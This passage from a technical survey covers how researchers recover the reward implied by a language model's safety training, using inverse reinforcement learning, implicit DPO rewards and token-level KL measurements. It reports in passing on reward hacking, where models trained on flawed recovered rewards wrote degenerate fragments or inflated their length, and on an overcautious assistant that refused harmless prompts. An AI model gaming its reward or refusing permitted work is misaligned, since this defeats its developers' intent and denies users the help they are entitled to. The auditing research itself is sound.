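A defender of reward recovery can argue, as Skalse and colleagues do formally, that ambiguity about the true reward doesn't matter when every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. For example, $Z(x)$ can be ignored when asking which of two responses to a single prompt the training favoured, because it is the same for both. But an auditor who wants to know which topics the training treated as most dangerous has to compare rewards across prompts, where $Z(x)$ can differ.

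*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (ICLR 2026) extends this to cases in which the candidate rewards disagree. It takes the feasible set, which is all the rewards that are equally plausible given the data, and measures how much performance a user could lose by relying on the wrong one. It then recommends the choice that does best in the worst case across the set. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this approach to judging which of two policies is better, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

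In the worked example, suppose an auditor must choose between two modifications of the aligned model without knowing whether the base model was the one in the table or a uniform one. The first moves 10 percentage points of probability from complying to partly complying, which raises average reward by 0.022 with the table's base but lowers it by 0.004 with a uniform base. The second moves the same 10 points from complying to refusing, which raises average reward by 0.026 with the table's base and 0.016 with a uniform base. The second is better with either base, so the auditor can recommend it without knowing which reward is correct. This matters in practice because experimenters have found several different recovered rewards that fit one model about equally well.

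The recommendation depends on which rewards are in the feasible set. If the auditor also has to consider a base model that refused 90% of the time, moving probability to refusal lowers average reward by 0.013 in that case, and neither modification is safe under every candidate. If the set includes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards, the method stops being useful. Any change that gains under one reward loses the same amount under its reverse, so the cautious choice is always to change nothing. To get a useful recommendation, the auditor has to exclude the reversed rewards by assumption, because no observation of the model's behaviour can rule them out.

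## Experiments that rebuild a known reward from a trained model

In several experiments, researchers have tried to recover a reward they already knew, so they could check the result. They train a base model on a chosen reward, often a classifier that scores text for toxicity. Then they estimate that reward from text the models write, without using the original. They compare the estimate with the original, and most also train a fresh copy of the base model on the estimate to see whether it behaves like the model trained on the original reward.

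Comparing scores shows how closely the recovered reward matches the training reward on a chosen set of texts. Training a new model on the recovered reward is a harder test, because it pushes the new model towards texts that neither earlier model wrote, and the recovered reward may be badly wrong on those texts. Neither check examines the aligned model's internals, so a recovered reward could pass both even if the aligned network had no internal reward.

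### Recovering a toxicity reward with the widest margin

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (70 million and 410 million parameters). It used maximum-margin IRL, which follows Ng and Russell in choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

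A language model converts each text $o$ into a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h(o)$. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the base model frozen and fitted one weight for each of these numbers, so the recovered reward is $R(o)=w^\top h(o)+b$. They fitted the weights on pairs made up of a non-toxic text $o^+$ and a toxic text $o^-$, using a loss that depends on the gap $g=R(o^+)-R(o^-)$:

$$L(g)=\begin{cases}-g & \text{if } g>0\\ -2g & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

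Scoring the toxic text 3 points higher than the other text adds 6 to the loss, while scoring it 3 points lower subtracts only 3. The fitting process therefore gives priority to avoiding wrong rankings.

The first test of the method was a toy task in which the 70M model completed sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". The training reward was about +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and about -0.5 for one on a toxic list. Before RLHF, the model produced 151 toxic adjectives in 500 completions, and afterwards it produced none. The recovered reward separated the two kinds of adjective with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90.

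In the main experiment, the known reward was a toxicity classifier. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can prompt toxic continuations. The table gives the estimated probability of a toxic continuation. The last row uses rewards recovered from RLHF runs that had barely changed the model's toxicity.

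| Training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| RLHF on the known reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| RLHF on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| RLHF on a reward recovered from a failed run | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is less informative because the original reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left little change to reproduce.

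Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the 70M reward after each of 60 passes of fitting. Eight versions had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.80, but they scored the same sentences differently. Some gave high scores to non-toxic sentences, while others gave very negative scores to toxic ones. Part of this variation may just be a shift in the arbitrary zero point, but differences in the gaps between scores would affect what a model learned from training on the reward.

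All eight versions came from a single fitting run on the same data and differ in how long the fitting had gone on, so there is little reason to think that each represents a different group of people. The researchers nevertheless regard the variety as a strength that reflects the variability of human preferences, and suggest that practitioners choose the version that suits their task.

### How much the labelled sentences contributed

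The paper describes its method as pairing the aligned model's outputs with the base model's. For the main experiment, however, the researchers fitted the reward on 1,500 comments from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and tested it on 500 more. They describe these comments as standing in for "perfect demonstrations", meaning what an ideally trained model would write. Anyone can train a toxicity classifier on labelled comments without an aligned model, so the two headline accuracies are weak evidence that researchers can recover a model's reward from its behaviour.

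The known reward misclassifies some sentences, and a reward recovered from behaviour should reproduce some of those errors. An appendix to the paper gives figures that can be used to check this for the 410M model. The recovered reward classified 74.0% of non-toxic and 95.2% of toxic test sentences correctly, an average of 84.6%. (This is lower than the headline figure, perhaps because of a different cut-off.) It agreed with the known reward on only 72.0% of sentences, while a failed recovery that called every sentence non-toxic agreed on 64.2%.

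These figures imply that the known reward matched the human labels about 83% of the time. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on roughly 70% to 73% of sentences even if their errors were independent. The labels alone can therefore explain the agreement, and there is hardly any evidence that the recovered reward reproduces the known reward's particular errors.

Rewording a single sentence could also affect the known and recovered rewards differently. When the researchers reworded a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the known reward rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 410M model's recovered reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75. When they removed an insult from a demand to stop editing a page, the known reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the 70M model's recovered reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

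The toy experiment used the models' own outputs, but the researchers kept only the aligned model's non-toxic outputs and the base model's toxic ones. This selection gives the method some of the information it is supposed to recover.

A later experiment by the same group at Imperial College London avoids the problem. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) collected 20,000 pairs of completions for each model, one from the base model and one from the aligned model, and always treated the aligned model's completion as preferred. They compared maximum-margin IRL with a maximum-entropy method, which fits the reward with the same logistic loss as an RLHF reward model. They also tested "failure-aware" versions that put extra weight on pairs the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They compared the results with the known reward using a distance that ignores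 scale and zero point and is 0 for a perfect match.

| Method, on Pythia-410M | F1 as a toxicity classifier | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that best sorted toxic from non-toxic text was farther from the known reward than either standard method, although the paper's text states the opposite. High classification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a method has recovered the reward. The version closest to the known reward needed toxicity labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

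Patel and colleagues also retrained a 360M model. Its toxicity rate fell to about 4% with the known reward, 6% with a failure-aware recovered reward and 9% with a standard recovered one. So behaviour alone yielded a usable reward, though a weaker one than the original. Recovery got worse for every method when few pairs contrasted a toxic completion from the base model with a non-toxic one from the aligned model, so an auditor would need to know which prompts bring out that difference.

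### Inferring a distribution over rewards

A single estimate doesn't show how many other rewards would have fitted equally well. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every reward in a chosen family. The family is again linear, so each reward is defined by a list of weights $\theta$ on the features $\phi(o)$ that a frozen language model computes from a text. Before using any data, the method assigns high probability to weights near zero and equal probability to positive and negative values.

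Each pair of completions then updates these beliefs. The probability that the aligned model's completion $o^+$ is preferred to the base model's completion $o^-$ follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(o^+\text{ preferred}\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big),\qquad \Delta\phi=\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Weights that make the observed preferences likely gain probability, and the rest lose it. The exact result has no simple formula, so the researchers approximated it with a bell curve for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

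The main test again used a toxicity classifier as the known reward, this time with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The average scores of toxic and non-toxic completions were 1.325 standard deviations apart for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.821 for Llama-3.1-8B. A randomly chosen non-toxic text outscored a randomly chosen toxic one about 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger.

The recovered rewards were less accurate, at 75% and 77%, at identifying which of two completions came from the aligned model, whose behaviour the reward is meant to explain. Their accuracy was bound to be limited because the untrained models' continuations were toxic only 12% to 26% of the time on high-risk prompts. If toxicity were all or nothing, a reward that measured only toxicity could identify the aligned completion in at most about a quarter of such pairs and would have to guess on the rest,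 for an accuracy of about 63%. The recovered rewards must therefore also use degrees of toxicity, or differences between the two models that are unrelated to toxicity.

Bou and colleagues repeated the procedure with a known reward for helpfulness. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same for the 1B model (0.725) and the 8B model (0.729). They describe helpfulness as a more nuanced task, which is consistent with its lower score on single texts, where a random good reply outscored a random bad one about 70% of the time.

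### What a narrowing distribution shows

Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the distribution as a central result. They measure it with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the logarithm of the volume that the plausible rewards occupy. For the 1B model, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round and −897 after the five-round procedure. They take this as evidence that the method reduces partial identifiability.

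But in a model like this one, the distribution narrows whatever the data contain. Precision is the inverse of the covariance, so a higher precision means a narrower distribution. To a good approximation, a round of data changes it as follows:

$$\text{new precision}=\text{old precision}+\alpha^2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the preference in pair $i$. No term in the sum can reduce the precision, whichever completion wins. For example, suppose a reward has a single weight with a prior standard deviation of 1, and we have $\alpha=1$ and 400 pairs that each differ by 1 on the feature. If the completion with more of the feature wins 300 times, the estimated weight is about 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If coin flips decide the winners, the estimate is about 0, with a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.10, even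 though the data contain no preference.

The comparison between one round and five is also hard to interpret, because exact Bayesian calculation gives the same final distribution whether a set of pairs is used all at once or split into five rounds. The narrowing with five rounds therefore comes from the extra data if the single round used fewer pairs, and from the approximation if it used the same pairs. Five rounds did not improve the fit to behaviour either way, since accuracy on pairs was 76.0% with the single round and 75.2% with five.

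A narrow distribution therefore shows that the data narrow the choice of reward within the chosen family, but not that the family contains the known reward. The known toxicity reward was a separate neural network, and there may be no set of weights on Llama's features that reproduces it. With enough data, the distribution will narrow around the linear reward that best fits the comparisons, even if that fit is poor.

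Patel and colleagues proved that requiring a larger score gap on hard pairs shrinks the set of acceptable rewards, and concluded that the distance from the true reward cannot increase. In their experiment, however, the distance rose from 0.709 with standard maximum entropy to 0.822 with the failure-aware version without labels. A smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward, and a rule that forces a large gap between two completions excludes any true reward that scores them almost equally.

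Retraining provides better evidence, and it shows that the data added after the first round improved the reward. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it hacked the reward by abandoning the subject to avoid toxic words, and answered one prompt with just "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round onwards, the completions were fluent and mostly on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the known reward.

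Neither the base model nor the aligned model normally writes such fragments, so the first-round comparisons would have given little information about how to score them. Training then steered the model towards texts that the estimate scored too highly. The distribution also gives an uncertainty for each text, which could have helped, but the retraining used only the average reward.

The researchers tested the uncertainty separately by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts. Uncertainty distinguished the outputs for these prompts from other outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier applied to the outputs scored about 0.56. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, which is partly expected because the formula for uncertainty in a linear model is itself close to a measure of distance.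 An auditor could still use high uncertainty as a warning not to rely on the recovered reward for unfamiliar texts.

### Contrasting outputs from before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, developed a method closer to the theory of KL-penalised training. Their contrastive IRL presents a reward network with five responses to the same prompt, one from the aligned model and four from the base model, in random order. The network gives each response a score, and its training makes the following probability as high as possible for the response that really came from the aligned model:

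$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is from the aligned model})=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The harmful request from the previous section's worked example shows why this recovers the implied reward. In that example, training tripled the probability of refusing and cut the probability of complying to 0.21 times its former value. Given one refusal and four compliant replies, the chance that the refusal came from the aligned model is 3.00 / (3.00 + 4 × 0.21), or 78%. To predict this correctly, the network has to score the refusal 2.64 higher than the compliant reply. Multiplying this difference by β = 0.1 gives 0.264, the gap between the two implied rewards in the example.

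The network therefore learns the log ratio from samples, without access to either model's probabilities. Beigi and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the result is unique up to a constant for each prompt, which agrees with the general theory.

The experiments used models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with five existing reward models serving in turn as the known reward. The rank correlations between recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction says they were all at least 0.89. The recovered and known rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, but one case is weak evidence that such rewards are harder to recover.

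The correlation rose with more data, from 0.79 with 5,000 contrastive pairs to 0.84 with 10,000, 0.87 with 25,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, but it was no higher with 100,000. Doubling the size of the reward network didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the amount of information in the difference in behaviour sets the remaining limit.

They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and compared the results with other ways of copying the aligned model.

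| Model | KL divergence to the aligned model | Average known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0458 | 2.15 |
| Trained to imitate the aligned model's outputs | 0.0442 | 3.78 |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 |
| Aligned model | 0 | 4.55 |

The model trained on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the aligned model's gain in known reward, but it closed only about half of the KL divergence from the aligned model, so the two still distributed probability over responses differently. Complete training with an exact reward and the same penalty would have brought the divergence to zero. The shortfall could come from the recovered reward or from incomplete training, and the experiment does not separate the two.

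DPO did slightly better on both measures by treating the aligned model's outputs as preferred and the base model's as rejected. It had no separate reward network, so copying a model's behaviour does not require an explicit reward. Contrastive IRL has the advantage of producing a reward that researchers can examine.

### Taking a recovered reward apart and repairing the model

Beigi and colleagues examined theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. The last layer of their reward network is linear, so the reward for any response is approximately a sum of contributions from individual features:

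$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $\omega_i$ is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the reward. The autoencoder was applied to the researchers' own reward network, not to the aligned model. Its features describe what distinguishes the two models' outputs, and are not evidence that the aligned model represents the same things internally.

One test case was an overcautious assistant that refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. To find the features responsible, the researchers used labelled examples of the fault, typically 100 to 500. They selected features that raised the reward on these examples and whose average contribution was at least two standard deviations above normal. They found 19 such features, which they grouped into stock refusals, hedging, and phrases about safety.

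They then retrained the assistant on a modified reward that kept the other features but penalised these 19. It now refused 8.2% of harmless prompts, while its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Removing the 19 features from the reward without penalising them lowered refusals of harmless prompts less, to 10.8%. The best existing method in the comparison reached 14.5%.

Penalising the suspect features did not make the assistant comply with more harmful requests, as it should have if the recovered reward had represented all refusals in the same way. This suggests that the recovered reward separated useful caution from formulaic caution, at least well enough to guide the repair.

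However, the labelled examples may account for some of the improvement. The rival methods, such as a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length, do not use examples of the fault. A fairer test would give the same examples to a method that does not recover a reward, for instance by training the assistant directly to answer the prompts it had wrongly refused. Because Beigi and colleagues' method needs examples, it can explain a fault someone has already noticed but is less suited to finding one that nobody expects, a limit they acknowledge.

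### Recovering a reward when training did not use one

As the theory predicts, researchers can also derive a reward from a model that was never trained on one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of IRL, and derives a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that learns a reward directly from demonstrations. Despite the title, other AI models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the demonstrations. PARED describes each response with eight named features, which cover ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of various topics, and length. It then fits a classifier to tell demonstrations from the responses of the model being trained, and uses the classifier's output as the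 reward. Because the features have names, a person can see what the reward favours.

In one run, the reward favoured longer responses. When the researchers kept the classifier fixed, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the real ones. When the researchers instead refitted the classifier as the model changed, responses stayed at about 648 tokens and beat the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% with the fixed classifier.

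Like Bou and colleagues' first-round reward, the estimate failed once training moved the model away from the texts used to fit it. Refitting helps someone who wants a better model, but it is less useful to an auditor because the refitted reward depends on the new model's mistakes as well as on the original demonstrations.

### From test models to deployed assistants

Each aligned model in these experiments was trained on one known reward. Beigi and colleagues used five reward models, but only one at a time. Many deployed assistants were trained on a mixture of changing rewards. These experiments don't show that the methods could recover such a mixture, or what the correct recovered reward would be.

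The experiments also recover the effect of only one stage of training. Joselowitz and colleagues began with models already trained on examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and Beigi and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as their base, so neither group tried to recover refusals learned by imitation. To explain all of an assistant's safety behaviour, an auditor would have to use the model from before fine-tuning as the base, and the recovered reward would then combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement.

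The models were also far smaller than the leading assistants, ranging from 70 million to about 8 billion parameters. Bou and colleagues found clearer separation on toxicity in the larger of their two main models, but almost no improvement on helpfulness, so there is no simple trend to extrapolate. Most of the work also concerns producing short, non-toxic continuations, a simpler task than deciding whether to refuse a request whose harmfulness depends on context.

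Patel and colleagues also knew what to look for. They had trained the model to avoid toxic text, so they chose prompts that draw it out, and they acknowledge that their recovered reward may therefore miss the model's broader preferences. Human-led audits for planted objectives are a harder test in this respect, because the investigators don't know the objective in advance.

Finally, the methods that learn from a model's own outputs generally need samples from both the base and the aligned model. Companies that sell access to an assistant rarely offer the version from before safety training. An outsider could substitute a different model as the base, but the recovered reward would then include every difference between the two models, from writing style to factual knowledge. As the worked example showed, the wrong base can reverse the ranking of refusal and compliance. For now, developers are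 best placed to use these methods on a commercial assistant, although they already have the training reward.

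## Measurements on output probabilities: how the implied reward generalises and where in a response it lies

The experiments in the previous section estimated rewards from samples of text. With the output probabilities of both the base and the aligned model, one can instead calculate the implied reward of any response, up to an unknown constant that depends only on the prompt. It is β times the log ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's. To test this reward, one can take pairs of responses to the same prompt that someone has already compared and count how often the preferred response gets the higher reward. The test requires neither the constant, which is the same for both responses, nor β, which scales both rewards equally.

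With the amount of data researchers have, a model trained with DPO often disagrees with a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons, though the two should agree given unlimited data. If Rafailov and colleagues were right in 2023 that a language model is "secretly a reward model", the DPO model should judge responses about as well as the separate reward model does.

### How well the implied reward judges unfamiliar responses

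Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this comparison on three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three collections of compared responses, then tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on pairs from five others. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on pairs from the same collection. On pairs from the other collections, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implied reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

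The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out what kind of unfamiliarity mattered. One test kept the summarising task and the people who judged the summaries, but moved from Reddit posts to news articles. Another kept the prompts but had different models write the responses. The implied reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

A gap of a few per cent can still matter when developers use the scores for further training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO and gave it two more rounds, using one of the two rewards to choose the preferred responses. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implied reward.

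### Judging a response without being able to write it

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that the difficulty of producing good responses does not explain why the implied reward does worse than a separate reward model. Some researchers had suspected that it did, because DPO also trains the model to produce good responses, whereas a separate reward model only has to recognise them, which is often easier.

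They compared two scores that start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The separate reward model, which they call explicit, computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response. The implied reward is calculated from the probabilities the network gives to the tokens of the response.

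Razin and colleagues proved that the implied reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training multiplies the probability of a correct response by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With both $\delta$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is 2.7. If the base model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could therefore still answer correctly fewer than three times in a trillion, even though its implied reward scores every correct response above every incorrect one.

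They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally very hard to find. Each prompt described a network, and each pair of responses contained one correct route and one incorrect one. After training, the implied reward of a 1-billion-parameter model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model. When the model had to write routes itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

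The same can happen with refusals. If training raises the probability that a model refuses some request from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, the implied reward for refusing at β = 0.1 is 0.230. This is twice the figure in the theory section's worked example, but the model still complies 999 times in 1,000. A high implied reward for refusing is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses.

### Why exact wording matters

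Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. Their proof deals with one-word responses and assumes that training adjusts only the network's last layer, which holds a separate list of weights for each word. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" in every training pair, the loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of these two words, and the rescaling that makes all probabilities add up to 1 cancels out of that difference. Training therefore changes the weights for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Agreed" and "Disagree". The probabilities of "Agreed" and "Disagree" both change by the same factor, so their implied rewards stay equal however long training lasts. When neither word in a pair appeared in training, the implied reward does no better than guessing.

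A separate reward model can generalise better than the implied reward because it scores hidden representations, which tend to reflect meaning. If the network represents "Agreed" and "Yes" similarly, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

With longer responses, the implied reward can do worse than guessing. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position sum to one, so raising the probability of one likely token tends to lower that of the others. A paraphrase consists largely of these other tokens, so training on a preferred response can lower the implied reward of other responses that mean the same thing.

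A controlled test of this used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, trained four small models to prefer agreement, and then reworded the replies. The implied reward and the separate reward model both ranked the original replies perfectly. The separate reward model also ranked the reworded replies perfectly, but the implied reward was right on only about 2% of the reworded pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had therefore taught it to prefer agreement in the trained wording and, as a side effect, disagreement in the new wording.

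A more realistic experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some training runs used general chat and others used mathematics. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
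| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implied reward lost the most accuracy when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. The clearest example is the mathematics models, whose accuracy fell from 97% to about chance on another set of mathematics problems. Razin and colleagues also trained versions that removed two other differences between the rewards, namely the implied reward's use of intermediate tokens and its comparison with a reference model. Neither change closed the gap.

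When the subject changed, the implied reward did as well or better. It had a large lead of 10 percentage points on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. However, the lead appeared only after training on chat data. After training on mathematics, both rewards were close to guessing on other subjects, so that comparison is weak evidence about which is better. The result also fits poorly with Lin and colleagues' test on news articles, where the implied reward did worse on new subject matter. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found almost no gap, while Razin and colleagues found one of 10 points for chat. The size of the gap evidently depends on details of the training and data.

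Both groups studied models trained by fitting the log ratio directly to comparisons. Neither tested the implied reward of a model trained by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, and neither focused on refusals.

Still, sensitivity to wording makes it hard to read a safety reward from log ratios. In the worked example, training raised the probability of refusing from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose the base model had two ways to refuse, "I cannot help with that" with probability 0.10 and "Sorry, no" with probability 0.15, and training moved them to 0.74 and 0.01. Refusing as a whole still has an implied reward of 0.110. But "I cannot help with that" has an implied reward of 0.200 and "Sorry, no" has one of −0.271, which is below the −0.154 for complying. An auditor who scored only "Sorry, no" would conclude that training had discouraged refusals. Adding up the probabilities of all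 refusals before taking the ratio avoids this mistake, but with a real model this requires sampling many responses and sorting them by meaning.

### Rewards derived from ordinary next-token training

DPO starts from comparisons between responses, but some researchers argue that a language model has a reward before it is trained on any comparisons, because learning to predict the next token is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

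Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the connection. As in the theory section, the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next token, while $s'$ is the text with that token added. One way to do IRL is to look for a policy that makes the same choices as the demonstrator and also ends up in the same states. Starting from an existing method of this kind, they derived the following loss for each token of a demonstration:

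$$-\ln \pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\lambda\,\big(v(s)+\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2$$

Here $v(s)$ estimates how well things will go from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, and only this term remains when $\lambda$ is zero. The expression in brackets is the token's reward up to a scale factor, so the squared term discourages large rewards. On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, training with the squared term performed as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning and gave more varied outputs.

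In ordinary training, $\lambda$ is zero and $v$ drops out of the loss, so any choice of $v$ gives a reward that fits the trained policy equally well. This is the potential-shaping ambiguity described in the theory section.

A stronger claim followed in 2025. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), its proponents proved that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward, which they call endogenous. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. It treats the network's raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, as an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of choosing that token. Subtracting the value of the next state gives the reward. Without discounting, that is

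$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The model's log probability for a token is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so the endogenous reward equals $\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$. The value terms are again potential shaping, so if nothing of value follows the end of a response, ranking responses to a given prompt by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model was to write them. In the worked example, the base model complied 70% of the time, so complying ranks first. This ranking would be a sensible standard of conduct only if the internet text the model learned from were near-optimal.

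The uniqueness that *LC-ERD* (2026) claims for the recovered reward comes from choosing the smallest reward that fits the data, under the assumption that behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. This choice is a normalisation, like setting the reward for refusing to zero, and does not show that the data fit one reward better than others. The logits are also ambiguous, because adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the next token's reward by 5 and lowers the previous token's by 5.

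*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a practical problem with rewards based on a model's own confidence, which is that they favour trivial text. Suppose a model gives one stock sentence a probability of 0.5 and each of fifty more interesting sentences a probability of 0.01. If the reward is the log probability, always writing the stock sentence gives a reward of −0.69, while keeping the original variety gives −2.65 on average. Training on this reward would eliminate the interesting sentences. The paper's remedy is to base the reward on how a specialist model, fine-tuned on good examples, differs from a generalist. *Beyond Imitation* similarly measures its token rewards against a baseline that the researchers choose. Both papers had to add a comparison to make a reward from next-token training useful, and for safety training the natural comparison is again the base model.

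### Where in a response the change lies

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so researchers can also see which tokens contribute. At any position, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' predictions is the average log ratio of the next token when it is sampled from the aligned model. Multiplying this by β gives the token's average implied reward. This shows where behaviour changed, which need not be where the model was rewarded during training.

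Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made this measurement on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model and calculated the divergence between each model's two versions at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

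The chat models' refusals were also formulaic. On the same instructions, Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To see how much these openings matter, the researchers supplied them to the base models, which had no safety training.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful outputs, Llama-2-7B | Harmful outputs, Gemma-7B |
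|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made the base models almost as safe as the chat models on this test. Ordinary text contains many refusals, and people who begin one rarely go on to do what they refused. The base models had already learned this pattern, so safety training only needed to make those opening words more likely.

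Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and the aligned model 96% of the time, and that both continue refusals in the same way. At β = 0.1, the implied reward of a complete refusal is 0.1 × ln(0.96/0.05), or 0.295. One of the Llama refusals that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. In a refusal of that length, the first few tokens would account for the whole reward.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the models encounter in training. During supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates refusals written by people, who refuse at the start of a reply, not halfway through a harmful one. During RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own responses. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful answer for the reward model to penalise. The theory's formula assumes that training has reached the optimal probability for every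 possible response, but here training effectively stopped short of the optimum for responses the model no longer produced.

### Why training changes later tokens less

Two later papers looked for the cause of shallow alignment in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to the network during training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to how language models learn from sequences. An early token influences all the predictions after it and so receives gradient from many parts of the loss, while a later token contributes only to its own prediction, and the long context before it dilutes its signal. According to the paper, this should happen with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike.

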